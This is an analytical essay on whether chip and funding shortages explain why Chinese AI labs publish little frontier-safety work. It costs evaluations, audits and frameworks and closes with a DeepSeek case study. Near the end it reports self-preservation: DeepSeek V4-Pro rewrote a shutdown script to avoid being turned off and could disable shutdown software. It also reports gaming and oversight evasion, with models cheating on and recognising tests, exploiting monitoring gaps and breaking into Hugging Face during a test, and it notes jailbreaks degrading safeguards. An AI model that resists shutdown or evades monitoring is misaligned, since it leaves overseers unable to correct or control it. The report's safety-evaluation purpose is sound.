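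The gap could easily widen. OpenAI's stock of chips has grown about fourfold a year since the end of 2023, so a Chinese lab that doubles its own every year still falls further behind. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, to deliver 500,000. But each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories struggle to produce advanced chips in large numbers. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Job advertisements from six companies, examined in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, suggest that Chinese labs still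 rely on Nvidia.

Chan attributes the start-ups' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot raised a lot of money over the summer, so the controls probably account for more of their shortage now than when Chan testified.

### How customers crowd out research

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described the effect of this shortage at a Beijing conference in January 2026. "We are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand," he said, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said this demand took up "the vast majority" of the compute, while OpenAI was putting enormous resources into next-generation research. Lin estimated that US labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute. He was talking about research in general, but the same pressure would apply to safety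 research.

Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips and needs 16,000 of them to serve customers, which leaves 4,000 for training and experiments. If demand grows by 10%, serving takes 17,600 chips and leaves 2,400 for research, a fall of 40%. In general, if serving takes a share *d* of the chips, each 1% of extra demand reduces research compute by *d*/(1 − *d*) percent. That is 4% in this example, where *d* is 0.8, and about 0.7% at a lab that uses 40% of its chips to serve customers.

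A lab can protect its research by turning customers away, as Moonshot did after launching Kimi K3, but it loses revenue. A safety experiment that uses 100 chips for a week would cost about $39,000 at the H100 rental price. DeepSeek reportedly thinks it can earn $38 per chip per hour, so if it had customers waiting for those chips, the same experiment would cost it about $640,000 in lost sales. The opportunity cost is much lower when chips would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek's off-peak discount suggests it has chips to spare outside Chinese working hours, and a lab could run many safety tests at night.

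Even when no customer is waiting for compute, a safety experiment displaces a more promising idea at a lab with few chips than at a lab with many. But it doesn't usually have to delay the flagship model. Epoch AI found from stock-market disclosures that MiniMax and Zhipu both used much more of their research compute for experiments than for final training runs. A safety team would therefore compete mainly with other experiments, many of which fail.

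Scarcity also affects how engineers spend their time. In the example with 20,000 chips, an engineer who makes serving 10% more efficient frees 1,600 chips and increases research compute by 40%. The same improvement would matter less at a lab with chips to spare. Chan finds that efficiency is a much more central part of research at Chinese labs than at US ones, largely out of necessity. Some of the people who do this work could otherwise build safety tests or study how models work.

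More chips might not produce more long-term research. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at the same conference as Lin that Chinese researchers were expert at getting the most out of few chips but lacked "a risk-taking spirit". Lin's company, Alibaba, rents out computing power and so has some choice over how much to keep for Qwen.

### Which safety work needs many chips

Traffic figures that DeepSeek published in March 2025 work out to about 31 million output tokens an hour for each eight-chip server. At that rate, a safety test of 10,000 questions with 2,000-token answers, or 20 million tokens in total, would take one server about 40 minutes.

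Hacking tests need more compute because the model works through long tasks on a simulated computer. With 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 500,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes a billion tokens. One server could generate them in about 32 hours at DeepSeek's rate. The test would take longer in practice because the model keeps rereading its earlier work and newer models may be slower. But even if it took ten times as long, it would use only about seven minutes of MiniMax's estimated research compute.

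The table ranks safety work by how much compute it needs, except for the last row, where the need depends on how many customers a lab has. The figures for the larger projects are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Safety work | What the chips do | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, documentation, incident reports | Nothing | None |
| Experts probing a chatbot, trials with novices | Ordinary chat | Negligible |
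| Standard question tests | Answer thousands of questions | One server for an hour or so |
| Hacking and loss-of-control tests | Attempt long tasks many times | One server for days or weeks |
| Tests of a model without its refusals | Train the refusals away, then run the tests | Tens to hundreds of chips for days |
| Interpretability research on a flagship model | Record the model's internal activity and train a second network on it | Hundreds of chips or more for weeks |
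| Alignment training research | Train versions of a large model and compare them | Hundreds to thousands of chips for weeks |
| Monitoring of customers' requests | Run a second model on every request | Grows with traffic |

Interpretability research can take little compute when the model is small. A common method for flagship models is to run the model on billions of words, record its internal activity, and train a second network to break that activity into recognisable concepts. Researchers have to repeat this for different parts of the model and redo much of the work when the lab trains a new one.

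Research on alignment training takes a lot of compute because researchers can't tell from a single model whether a method works. They need to compare versions trained with and without it, and they may need large models because small ones don't always show the behavior they want to prevent. Training five versions, each on 512 chips for a week, would use all of MiniMax's estimated research compute for about 19 hours, but OpenAI's total stock of chips for only 15 minutes.

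Monitoring can be even harder to run when chips are scarce. If a second model that checks for dangerous requests adds 5% to the compute needed for each request, a lab that uses 16,000 of its 20,000 chips to serve customers would need 800 more. Those would come out of the 4,000 chips left for research, reducing its research compute by a fifth. A lab of the same size that used only 8,000 chips for customers would need 400 more, or about 3% of its research compute.

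### Evidence from model releases and universities

SemiAnalysis found no published safety results for 826 of the 857 models that the nine developers have released since 2021. Companies short of chips could release so many models partly because many were small or variants of others, which take little compute to train. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's AI industry as a whole more than a single training run. A lab can gather enough chips to train one good model and still be short of chips for everything else.

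The releases are compatible with a chip shortage, but they make it a poor explanation for the missing tests. Running the billion-token hacking test on all 826 models, again allowing ten times as much compute as DeepSeek's figures suggest, would have taken about four days of MiniMax's estimated research compute, and the nine companies had more than five years to do it. Some labs may have run tests and kept the results private, but a chip shortage doesn't explain that either.

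Chinese labs also find enough compute to measure what their models do well. Moonshot, for example, reported K3.1 Pro's score on a command-line test, and a hacking test of similar length would need about as much compute. A lab that publishes only the command-line score probably had enough chips to run both tests, though it may have lacked security specialists or time before the launch.

Most of China's leading frontier-safety groups are at universities, which generally have far fewer chips than the companies. Academics can study small open models, write new tests and probe larger models through an API. They also have no paying customers waiting for their chips, so they give up less by using them for experiments.

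Having so little compute limits what universities can do. A method that makes a small model more honest may fail on a flagship model, and academics can't try it during the flagship's training unless the developer lets them. They also can't test a model before launch without early access. A developer could give a university that access while using few of its own chips, especially if the university ran the tests on its own machines, so chip scarcity doesn't explain why a developer would refuse.

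OpenAI's history suggests that a lab can do serious safety work with much less compute than the leading US labs have now. By the end of 2023, when OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, it had published dangerous-capability evaluations of GPT-4 and set up an alignment research team. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so ByteDance or Tencent would have as much compute as OpenAI had then if it received all the H200s that the US has cleared. But OpenAI was leading the field in 2023, and a Chinese company trying to catch up would find it harder to take chips from its next model.

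### What a shortage of chips can explain

A shortage of chips is a good explanation for a lab's lack of interpretability research on flagship models, its lack of full-scale alignment training experiments, and its weak monitoring of customers' requests, especially at start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Tests that require extra training are a borderline case. Zhipu would need only a small part of its research compute to train a model to stop refusing requests and then test it, but it might delay this in the weeks before a launch, when every team wants chips.

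Writing a safety framework, covering safety in system cards and running standard tests take few chips or none, although they do take staff and money, so the chip shortage doesn't explain why a lab fails to do them. The shortage is also a poor excuse for publishing test results late, because a test uses the same amount of compute before a launch as after it.

The rule on renting chips abroad will soon provide more evidence. If the rule leaves a lab with less compute from February 2027, the lab may well cut back on large safety experiments. But if the lab also stops running hour-long safety tests while still publishing coding and mathematics scores, it will have dropped those tests because of its priorities.

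## What frontier-safety work costs

A lab doing safety work pays for chips, researchers, outside testers and security, and it loses sales if testing delays a launch. The estimates below assume that a safety researcher in China costs $290,000 a year, about twice Zhipu's average pay, and that an H100 chip rents for $2.35 an hour.

| Kind of work | Approximate cost | What drives the cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
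| Publishing results the lab already has | $22,000 per model | Staff time | Estimate |
| Standard dangerous-capability evaluations | Up to $340,000 per model in compute, plus staff | Long tasks and repeated runs | Calculated from published costs |
| Outside audit | $300,000 to $600,000 for a light one, $1 million or more for a thorough one | Outside testers | Published, very uncertain |
| Safety framework | $290,000 to write, $580,000 a year to maintain | Staff time | Estimate |
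| Research team of 20 | $16 million a year | Compute and salaries | Estimate |
| Protection of model weights | $3 million a year for a basic security team, tens of billions for the highest level | Security staff, buildings and hardware | Estimate for the first, published for the second |
| Three-week delay | $2.4 million in gross profit | Lost sales | Estimate for a lab of MiniMax's size |

### Publishing results

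If a lab has already tested a model, publishing the results takes only staff time. Writing up the methods, checking the numbers and removing details that would help an attacker might take two people two weeks and cost about $22,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes a shared format for test results and software that converts the logs of common testing tools into that format in one step. Publishing in this format also saves other researchers from paying to repeat the tests.

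Publishing bad safety results could cost a lab more than writing them up, because the results might put off customers or attract regulators. Rich labs have the same reason to keep bad results secret.

### Running dangerous-capability evaluations

The most useful published prices are for tests of AI agents, which work through long tasks on a computer. RE-Bench, METR's test of whether an agent can do AI research, costs $140 to $840 for a single pass. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for nine tests on nine models, or roughly $4,400 per model. These tests cover ordinary skills such as coding and web browsing, but tests of hacking or loss of control work in much the same way.

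One run isn't enough for a reliable result. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed on all eight. Safety testers worry instead that a model which fails once will succeed on a later try, since an attacker can keep trying. Eight runs of the nine tests would cost about $36,000 per model. A lab testing its own model would probably pay less, because these figures include the prices companies charge outsiders for access.

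Hacking tests are getting more expensive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before. A test that used to take a billion output tokens might now take 50 billion. At the serving speed DeepSeek reported in 2025, generating that many would take one eight-chip server about 1,600 hours and cost about $30,000. The cost would be $300,000 if slower models and repeated reading of earlier work raised it tenfold.

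Some tests also need expensive materials. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), customers asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said information about each flaw would cost him $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, although EquiStamp could spread that over several customers. A lab also has to isolate the models it tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

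Staff time is harder to reduce than compute. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Someone then has to read what the model did and work out whether a low score means it couldn't do the task or chose not to. Biology tests also need specialists. Five full-time evaluators would cost a Chinese lab about $1.5 million a year.

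A lab behind the frontier can spend less on evaluation because it can use tests that others have built. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that any given ability also soon becomes much cheaper to run. The talk still estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

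### Paying outside testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside audit and gives rough prices for them, "with very high uncertainty". At the first level, which costs $300,000 to $600,000, auditors work for a few weeks or months and mostly rely on what the company tells them. At the second, which costs $1 million or more, they gather their own evidence, for example by repeating the company's tests and checking that the model it tested is the one it sells. The top two levels require continuous access and would cost several million dollars a year. The paper considers the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible, and recommends the first as a minimum for frontier AI.

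The second level's price is consistent with the staff time involved. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, evaluates models from the big labs every couple of weeks. In 2026 it also placed six evaluators at OpenAI for a four-month pilot. That is two person-years of work, which would cost about $580,000 at the Chinese pay assumed here, before compute and overheads.

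Some outside testing costs a lab almost nothing in fees. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says they give it free access to their models for evaluations. The lab pays for the computing and for the time its engineers spend answering questions. A Chinese lab might hesitate to give a US nonprofit early access, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model at their own expense.

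### Scott Alexander's calculation

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that a lab's evaluations would cost $25 million. He started from the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million, and went above their total because companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits. The tests would add 0.1% to the cost of GPT-6 if training cost $25 billion, and about 0.03% at his upper figure of $75 billion.

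METR has grown beyond his estimate. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists METR's 2025 expenses as $8.2 million. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, though it may spend that money over several years. But METR and Apollo also do work that a single lab wouldn't need to copy, such as testing other companies' models and investigating incidents. A lab with one flagship model could probably still run its evaluations for less than $25 million a year.

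The lab employees Alexander consulted thought the full burden, including delay, complexity and staff time, would be about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. For GPT-6 that would be at least $250 million.

The burden on a Chinese start-up depends on whether safety work costs a fixed sum or a fixed percentage of research spending. A fixed $250 million would take about 40% of the roughly $600 million that Zhipu or MiniMax spends on research in a year, and the second premise of the scarcity argument would clearly hold. One percent of that spending would be only $6 million. Most of these costs are closer to a fixed percentage, because a company with more teams has more people to coordinate and one with higher sales loses more by delaying a launch. The cost of building a test is closer to a fixed sum, but a small lab can use tests that others have already built.

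### Writing and keeping a safety framework

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled in 2025. Many of these frameworks are public, and METR publishes a list of the elements they share, so a newcomer doesn't have to start from scratch. Three people could probably write a framework in four months for $290,000.

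Keeping the framework up to date takes longer. By April 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.1 of its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, writes internal reports on its safeguards and brings in outside reviewers. Anthropic's earlier *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes how the company relied on two research teams to work out which abilities would require stronger protection. A smaller lab might manage with two full-time people, together costing $580,000 a year, if its evaluators also do some of this work.

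Keeping the promises in a safety framework can cost a lab far more than writing the document. If a lab promises not to release a model until it has passed certain tests, a single failure could delay a launch by months. A vague framework avoids such delays but does less to prevent harm. A lab that publishes no framework may be avoiding the promises, since it can almost certainly afford to write one.

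### A standing research team

The smallest research groups cost little to run. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Annual Budget* gives the 2025 fundraising target of Apart Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, as $955,000, including $691,200 for eight full-time staff, or about $86,000 each.

A lab has to pay its safety researchers more because they could earn a lab's salary working on stronger models instead. Barnes says the pay at AI companies hurts even METR's recruiting. Twenty researchers at $290,000 each would cost $5.8 million a year, and they would also need compute. Zhipu's research spending, excluding pay, is about $500,000 a year per employee. If each safety researcher received that much in chips and services, the team would cost about $16 million a year including salaries, or about 2.5% of Zhipu's research spending. A team that trained many versions of large models would cost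 more.

### Protecting model weights

The cost of protecting model weights depends on who might steal them. The research organization RAND has defined five security levels, which *Security*, another FAR.AI talk, explains. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to withstand a government that makes the lab its top target. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that full-scale level 5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them. No start-up could afford that, and Nevo writes that no existing facility meets the standard.

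A basic program costs far less. Ten security engineers at $290,000 each would cost about $3 million a year, though this excludes equipment and might not be enough for level 3. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, finds that building security features into a data center is cheaper than adding them later. A lab that rents its chips can't rebuild the data center, so it has to rely on the owner. Time is also a constraint, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

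Even a rich lab has reasons to spend too little on security. IAPS points out that a company doesn't bear all the harm from a theft, and Nevo adds that spending heavily puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same.

For most Chinese labs, protecting model weights is a small part of the cost of frontier-safety work, because they publish their weights. The cost matters more for closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and for any model a lab decides is too dangerous to publish.

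### What 1%, 3% and 10% would buy

The table shows what a start-up that spends $600 million a year on research could buy if it spent 1%, 3% or 10% of that on frontier safety. Renting one H100 for a year costs about $20,600. The split between people and chips in each budget is illustrative.

| Share of research spending | Budget | Researchers | H100s, rented all year | Outside audits | Specialists and test materials |
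|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 million | 8 ($2.3 million) | 80 ($1.7 million) | $1 million | $1 million |
| 3% | $18 million | 25 ($7.3 million) | 350 ($7.2 million) | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| 10% | $60 million | 70 ($20.4 million) | 1,500 ($30.9 million) | $5 million | $3.7 million |

With 1%, the lab could run standard tests on every major model, maintain a framework and pay for one thorough audit a year, but it would have little time left for original research. With 3%, it could also study how its flagship model works internally, which takes hundreds of chips for weeks. With 10%, it could train and compare large models to find out whether an alignment method works. Five versions, each needing 512 chips for a week, would take its 1,500 chips just under two weeks.

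The share of a lab's resources that a given safety budget represents depends on whether one counts staff or compute. At Zhipu, the eight researchers in the first row would be about 0.8% of all staff, and the 80 chips would be about 0.3% of its estimated research compute.

Researchers could easily cost more than this. If each one cost $580,000 and nothing else changed, the 1% budget would still cover four people. That is enough to run tests, but perhaps not to maintain a framework as well.

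### The cost of delay

A lab that delays a model's release for testing loses sales, and the lost revenue can exceed the cost of the tests. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in June 2026 that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the most profitable period. Ball was objecting to US government limits on releases, but his reasoning also applies to delays caused by a lab's own tests.

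MiniMax's revenue was about $4.5 million a week in the first half of 2026. If a new model would double that until a rival matched the model on a fixed date, a three-week delay in releasing it would cost MiniMax $13.5 million in revenue. At the company's gross margin of 17.9%, the lost gross profit would be $2.4 million, because MiniMax would also avoid the cost of serving those customers. That is about seven times the $340,000 of compute for the tests.

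Thin margins from the price war leave a lab with less money for tests, but they also reduce the profit it loses by waiting.

Besides reducing gross profit, a delayed release can lose a lab customers. Five Chinese companies released new models within ten days in October 2026. If a model would lead its rivals for only six weeks, a three-week delay would halve that lead, and some customers might choose another model and stay with it. Labs preparing to sell shares have even more to lose. If a delay left Moonshot's annualized revenue $20 million lower at its listing, and investors still valued the company at 50 times that revenue, it would be worth $1 billion less. Its cash would barely change, but its founders and investors would hold less valuable shares.

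Much of this delay is avoidable. The tests take hours or days of computing, and a lab can run most of them on unfinished versions of a model while training continues. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, also wants outside testing during training, though his reason is that a dangerous model could already do harm inside the lab. The lab would still have to check the final version, but that might take days instead of weeks. If the tests found a serious danger, the delay would be longer, but the lab would have a good reason to wait.

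A lab doesn't need to test every release equally. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, treats a planned increase in model size and the difficulty of reversing a release as factors in deciding when to test. A minor update might need only a few hours of checks, while a much larger open-weight model would need full tests before the lab releases the weights. The lab could meanwhile sell access through its API, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

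Labs with far more money also cut testing time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with new US models instead of weeks. They often share with other testers one access point that limits how many requests they can send. Pressure to launch quickly can therefore reduce safety work even when a lab can easily pay for it.

### What a loss-making lab can afford

Suppose a start-up releases four major models a year. It runs the standard tests on each and publishes the results, employs five evaluators and two people to maintain its framework, and pays for one light audit. At the prices above, this costs about $4 million a year, or less than 1% of what Zhipu or MiniMax spends on research. Both companies can afford that despite their losses. If complexity and delay made the work ten times as expensive, as Alexander's informants suggested for a large lab, it would take about 6.5% of their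 research spending, which would be a real sacrifice but still possible. A start-up with a tenth of their research budget would spend the same share even without those extra costs.

So the second premise fails for publishing results, running standard tests and writing a framework, at least at start-ups as well funded as Zhipu and MiniMax. It holds better for research teams that need a lot of compute, and clearly holds for protecting weights from governments. Delay falls in between, because a lab has the money to wait a few weeks but may decide that it can't if it expects rivals to overtake it in that time.

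## DeepSeek: a lab financed by a hedge fund

A basic safety program for a start-up costs roughly $4 million a year. DeepSeek could probably have paid for one ever since it was founded in 2023, because its money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Until June 2026 it had no outside investors and no urgent need to earn a profit. If a shortage of money were the main reason labs didn't do safety work, DeepSeek should have had a better safety record than labs that depended on repeated funding rounds.

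### High-Flyer's money and chips

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund whose trades are chosen by computer models. Liang co-founded it in 2015, and by 2019 it ranked as China's top hedge fund, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Press reports put its assets at more than 100 billion yuan at their peak in 2021 and about 70 billion yuan ($10 billion) in early 2026. Its funds gained about 57% on average in 2025. If High-Flyer ended that year with 70 billion yuan and kept a fifth of its clients' gains, as many hedge funds do, it would have earned roughly 5 billion yuan ($700 million). Its income varies with the markets, and outsiders don't know how much of it went to DeepSeek.

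The fund also had chips. Liang said it went from one graphics chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centers. Only four other Chinese companies, all of them big technology companies, had that many chips. High-Flyer bought these A100s before the US restricted their sale in October 2022. In a 2023 interview cited by CSIS, Liang said High-Flyer had the computing power and "ample R&D budgets" to support DeepSeek's research.

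DeepSeek's best-known cost figure makes the lab look much poorer than it is. Its paper on the V3 model reports 2,788,000 hours of computing on H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. That covers renting chips for the final training run, but not earlier experiments, failed runs, data, salaries or buying the chips. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1 covers even less, because R1 started from a finished V3. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had together spent $1.63 billion on servers.

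The compute for standard dangerous-capability evaluations might cost up to $340,000 per model. This is 6% of V3's $5.576 million training cost but only 0.02% of the $1.63 billion server cost. The servers last for years and are used for many models, so the true share is somewhere in between, though much closer to 0.02%.

### Safety results for each release

DeepSeek did some safety testing on its first large model. A team of 20 people from different fields wrote about 2,400 questions on subjects such as discrimination and illegal acts, and the company published the results in January 2024. The table shows what followed, with results from DeepSeek or a tester it hired in the last column.

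| Model | Released | Safety results at launch | Safety results published later |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | No dangerous-capability evaluation | None known |
| V3 | December 2024 | Some | None known |
| R1 | January 2025 | None | Paper in *Nature*, September 2025 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | None | None known |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | None | None known |
| V4 | April 2026 | None | Tested as a comparison in Concordia AI's report, November 2026 |
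| V4-Pro, August version | August 2026 | None known | Concordia AI's report, November 2026 |

The launch entries for V3, R1, V3.1 and V4 follow SemiAnalysis, which found safety documentation at launch only for V3. SemiAnalysis may have counted the V3 paper's use of RewardBench, a test with a safety section. In RewardBench, a model sees two answers to the same request and has to pick the better one. The safety section therefore measures whether V3 can recognize a suitable refusal, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

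Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models* calls the *Nature* paper DeepSeek's first published safety evaluation. That description overlooks the 2024 test. The *Nature* paper doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's finding on R1, because it came out eight months after the model, and anyone could download R1 during those months.

In the paper's supplementary material, DeepSeek compared R1 with other companies' models on public safety tests and on about 1,100 of its own questions in Chinese and English. It also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 itself as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that the filters around its online service made R1 safer. R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. These tests mostly measure R1's refusals, not its dangerous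 capabilities, and only some of the requests involve severe harm.

DeepSeek released V3.2 less than three months after the paper, and the model's system card mentioned no safety tests. The company already had its own test questions, a collection of jailbreaks and a method for scoring the answers, so running the tests again on V3.2 would have cost very little.

### Whether money was the obstacle

DeepSeek had a rich owner and had already built some tests, but it published no safety results when it launched R1, V3.1, V3.2 or V4. This suggests that it could have paid for safety testing and chose to do other things, though there are several possible objections to that inference.

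High-Flyer's cash couldn't buy restricted chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* links V4's late arrival to the work of moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips. After the launch, DeepSeek admitted that it didn't have enough chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A lab this short of chips has a good reason not to train five versions of a large model to study alignment. But even a billion-token hacking test would take only about 2,600 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of V3's final training run.

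DeepSeek's staff was also small, with fewer than 200 people in early 2025 according to press reports. Five evaluators and two people to maintain a safety framework would have been at least 3.5% of them, a much larger share than at Zhipu. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, Liang says that half of the core researchers were labeling data because DeepSeek couldn't afford labeling of the quality that US labs pay for. Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. If it is, the remark is some of the best evidence that DeepSeek was short of money, since a company would not normally have its best researchers label data if it could easily pay someone else to do it.

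The same transcript, 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), also weakens the point about staff. In it, Liang says that formal projects should take up no more than half of employees' time, and that they can spend the rest exploring whatever they like, without asking anyone, as long as there is enough compute. In a company of 200 people, that would be up to 100 person-years of free research time a year. Researchers could have used some of it to study dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek could also have hired outsiders, as it did in 2026, when Concordia AI designed and ran the tests without DeepSeek's help.

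Liang founded DeepSeek to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. He may well have regarded every yuan and every chip as already committed to that goal, so having a rich owner didn't necessarily give DeepSeek spare money for safety. In that case, the safety work is missing because of his priorities rather than scarcity, and he would put new money into stronger models too. He also gave up revenue to keep prices low, so DeepSeek didn't put everything it could into research.

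DeepSeek may test its models and keep the results private. An anonymous source has claimed that it tests them for dangerous capabilities before release. The *Nature* paper makes this slightly more plausible because it shows that DeepSeek can do detailed testing, although the company may have tested R1 only after the launch. If the claim is true, DeepSeek's record is better than it looks, but lack of money is still a poor explanation for not publishing the results, since writing them up would cost around $22,000 per model.

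High-Flyer's money is therefore strong evidence against scarcity as an explanation for the missing tests and documents. It is much weaker evidence when it comes to research that needs thousands of chips, because DeepSeek may never have had enough of them.

### The funding rounds of 2026

DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in June 2026. It raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion. 界面新闻 lists the main contributions:

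| Investor | Contribution, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| The battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| Two smaller investment firms | 1.5 each |

Liang's own share was about $3 billion, enough to pay for a basic safety program costing $4 million a year for more than 700 years. He may not have had all of it in cash when DeepSeek was releasing V3 and R1, but he very likely could have found $4 million.

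The company then sought about 50 billion yuan more. It suspended this second round in July, when posts about the leaked transcript spread online, according to Stanciuc's *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (2026). By late October it had completed the round at $15 billion, nearly double the original target and more than the $12 billion in earlier reports. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) adds that DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai in early 2027. If the reports describe separate sums, DeepSeek raised about $22 billion during the year, roughly three times as much as Moonshot.

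Liang wanted this money mainly for compute. "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," he told investors, in the translation quoted by Stan. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese models use tens of billions. He said training one of the largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

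He said this before the first round closed. The $7.4 billion from that round comes to $148,000 for each of the 50,000 GB300s, which is more than the chips cost, although DeepSeek would also need buildings and electricity. But the US has not approved GB300s for sale to China, so after June DeepSeek's main difficulty was probably getting the chips rather than paying for them. Liang said it would be ideal to spend the money within half a year, because Nvidia chips were worth more to him than money in the bank. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek is also building a data center that will draw about a gigawatt of power, and may design its own chips.

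Liang's figure for DeepSeek's chips is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's early 2025 estimate that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s, or roughly 28,000 H100-equivalents. If most of Liang's 20,000 were new in May 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before that. High-Flyer may have kept some chips for trading, or SemiAnalysis may have overcounted. If Liang is right, DeepSeek had a better excuse for not doing large alignment experiments than outsiders thought, though it would still have had enough chips for tests.

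He was also fairly relaxed about the company's survival. He expected annualized revenue of several hundred million dollars in 2026 and thought about $1 billion would be enough for DeepSeek to stop consuming cash. He said selling API access alone might support a listed company even if its technology stopped improving.

Liang's plans give DeepSeek more reason to do frontier-safety work. He expects AI that keeps learning after training to become able to do research and develop its own next version. In 凤凰网科技's summary of this plan, he describes the change as gradual but mentions no tests or safeguards for it. He also said DeepSeek would probably publish the weights of its strongest model, because he saw no benefit in keeping it closed.

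### Safety work after the funding

DeepSeek began to publish more about safety in the months after its first funding round. On 26 November Concordia AI released *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee agreed in advance, but had no right to change or veto the findings.

Concordia AI tested V4-Pro's abilities in hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It ran the tests with and without extra guardrails, such as external filters, and compared the model with its April version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI. V4-Pro could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. In all five areas, its dangerous abilities were below those of the best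 open and closed models.

The safeguards had improved a lot since April but were still weak under attack. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights don't get those guardrails. In one loss-of-control test, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being turned off. It did this in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognized such tests as tests, so these percentages may not show how it would behave in ordinary use.

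Another set of tests had found similar problems a month earlier. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

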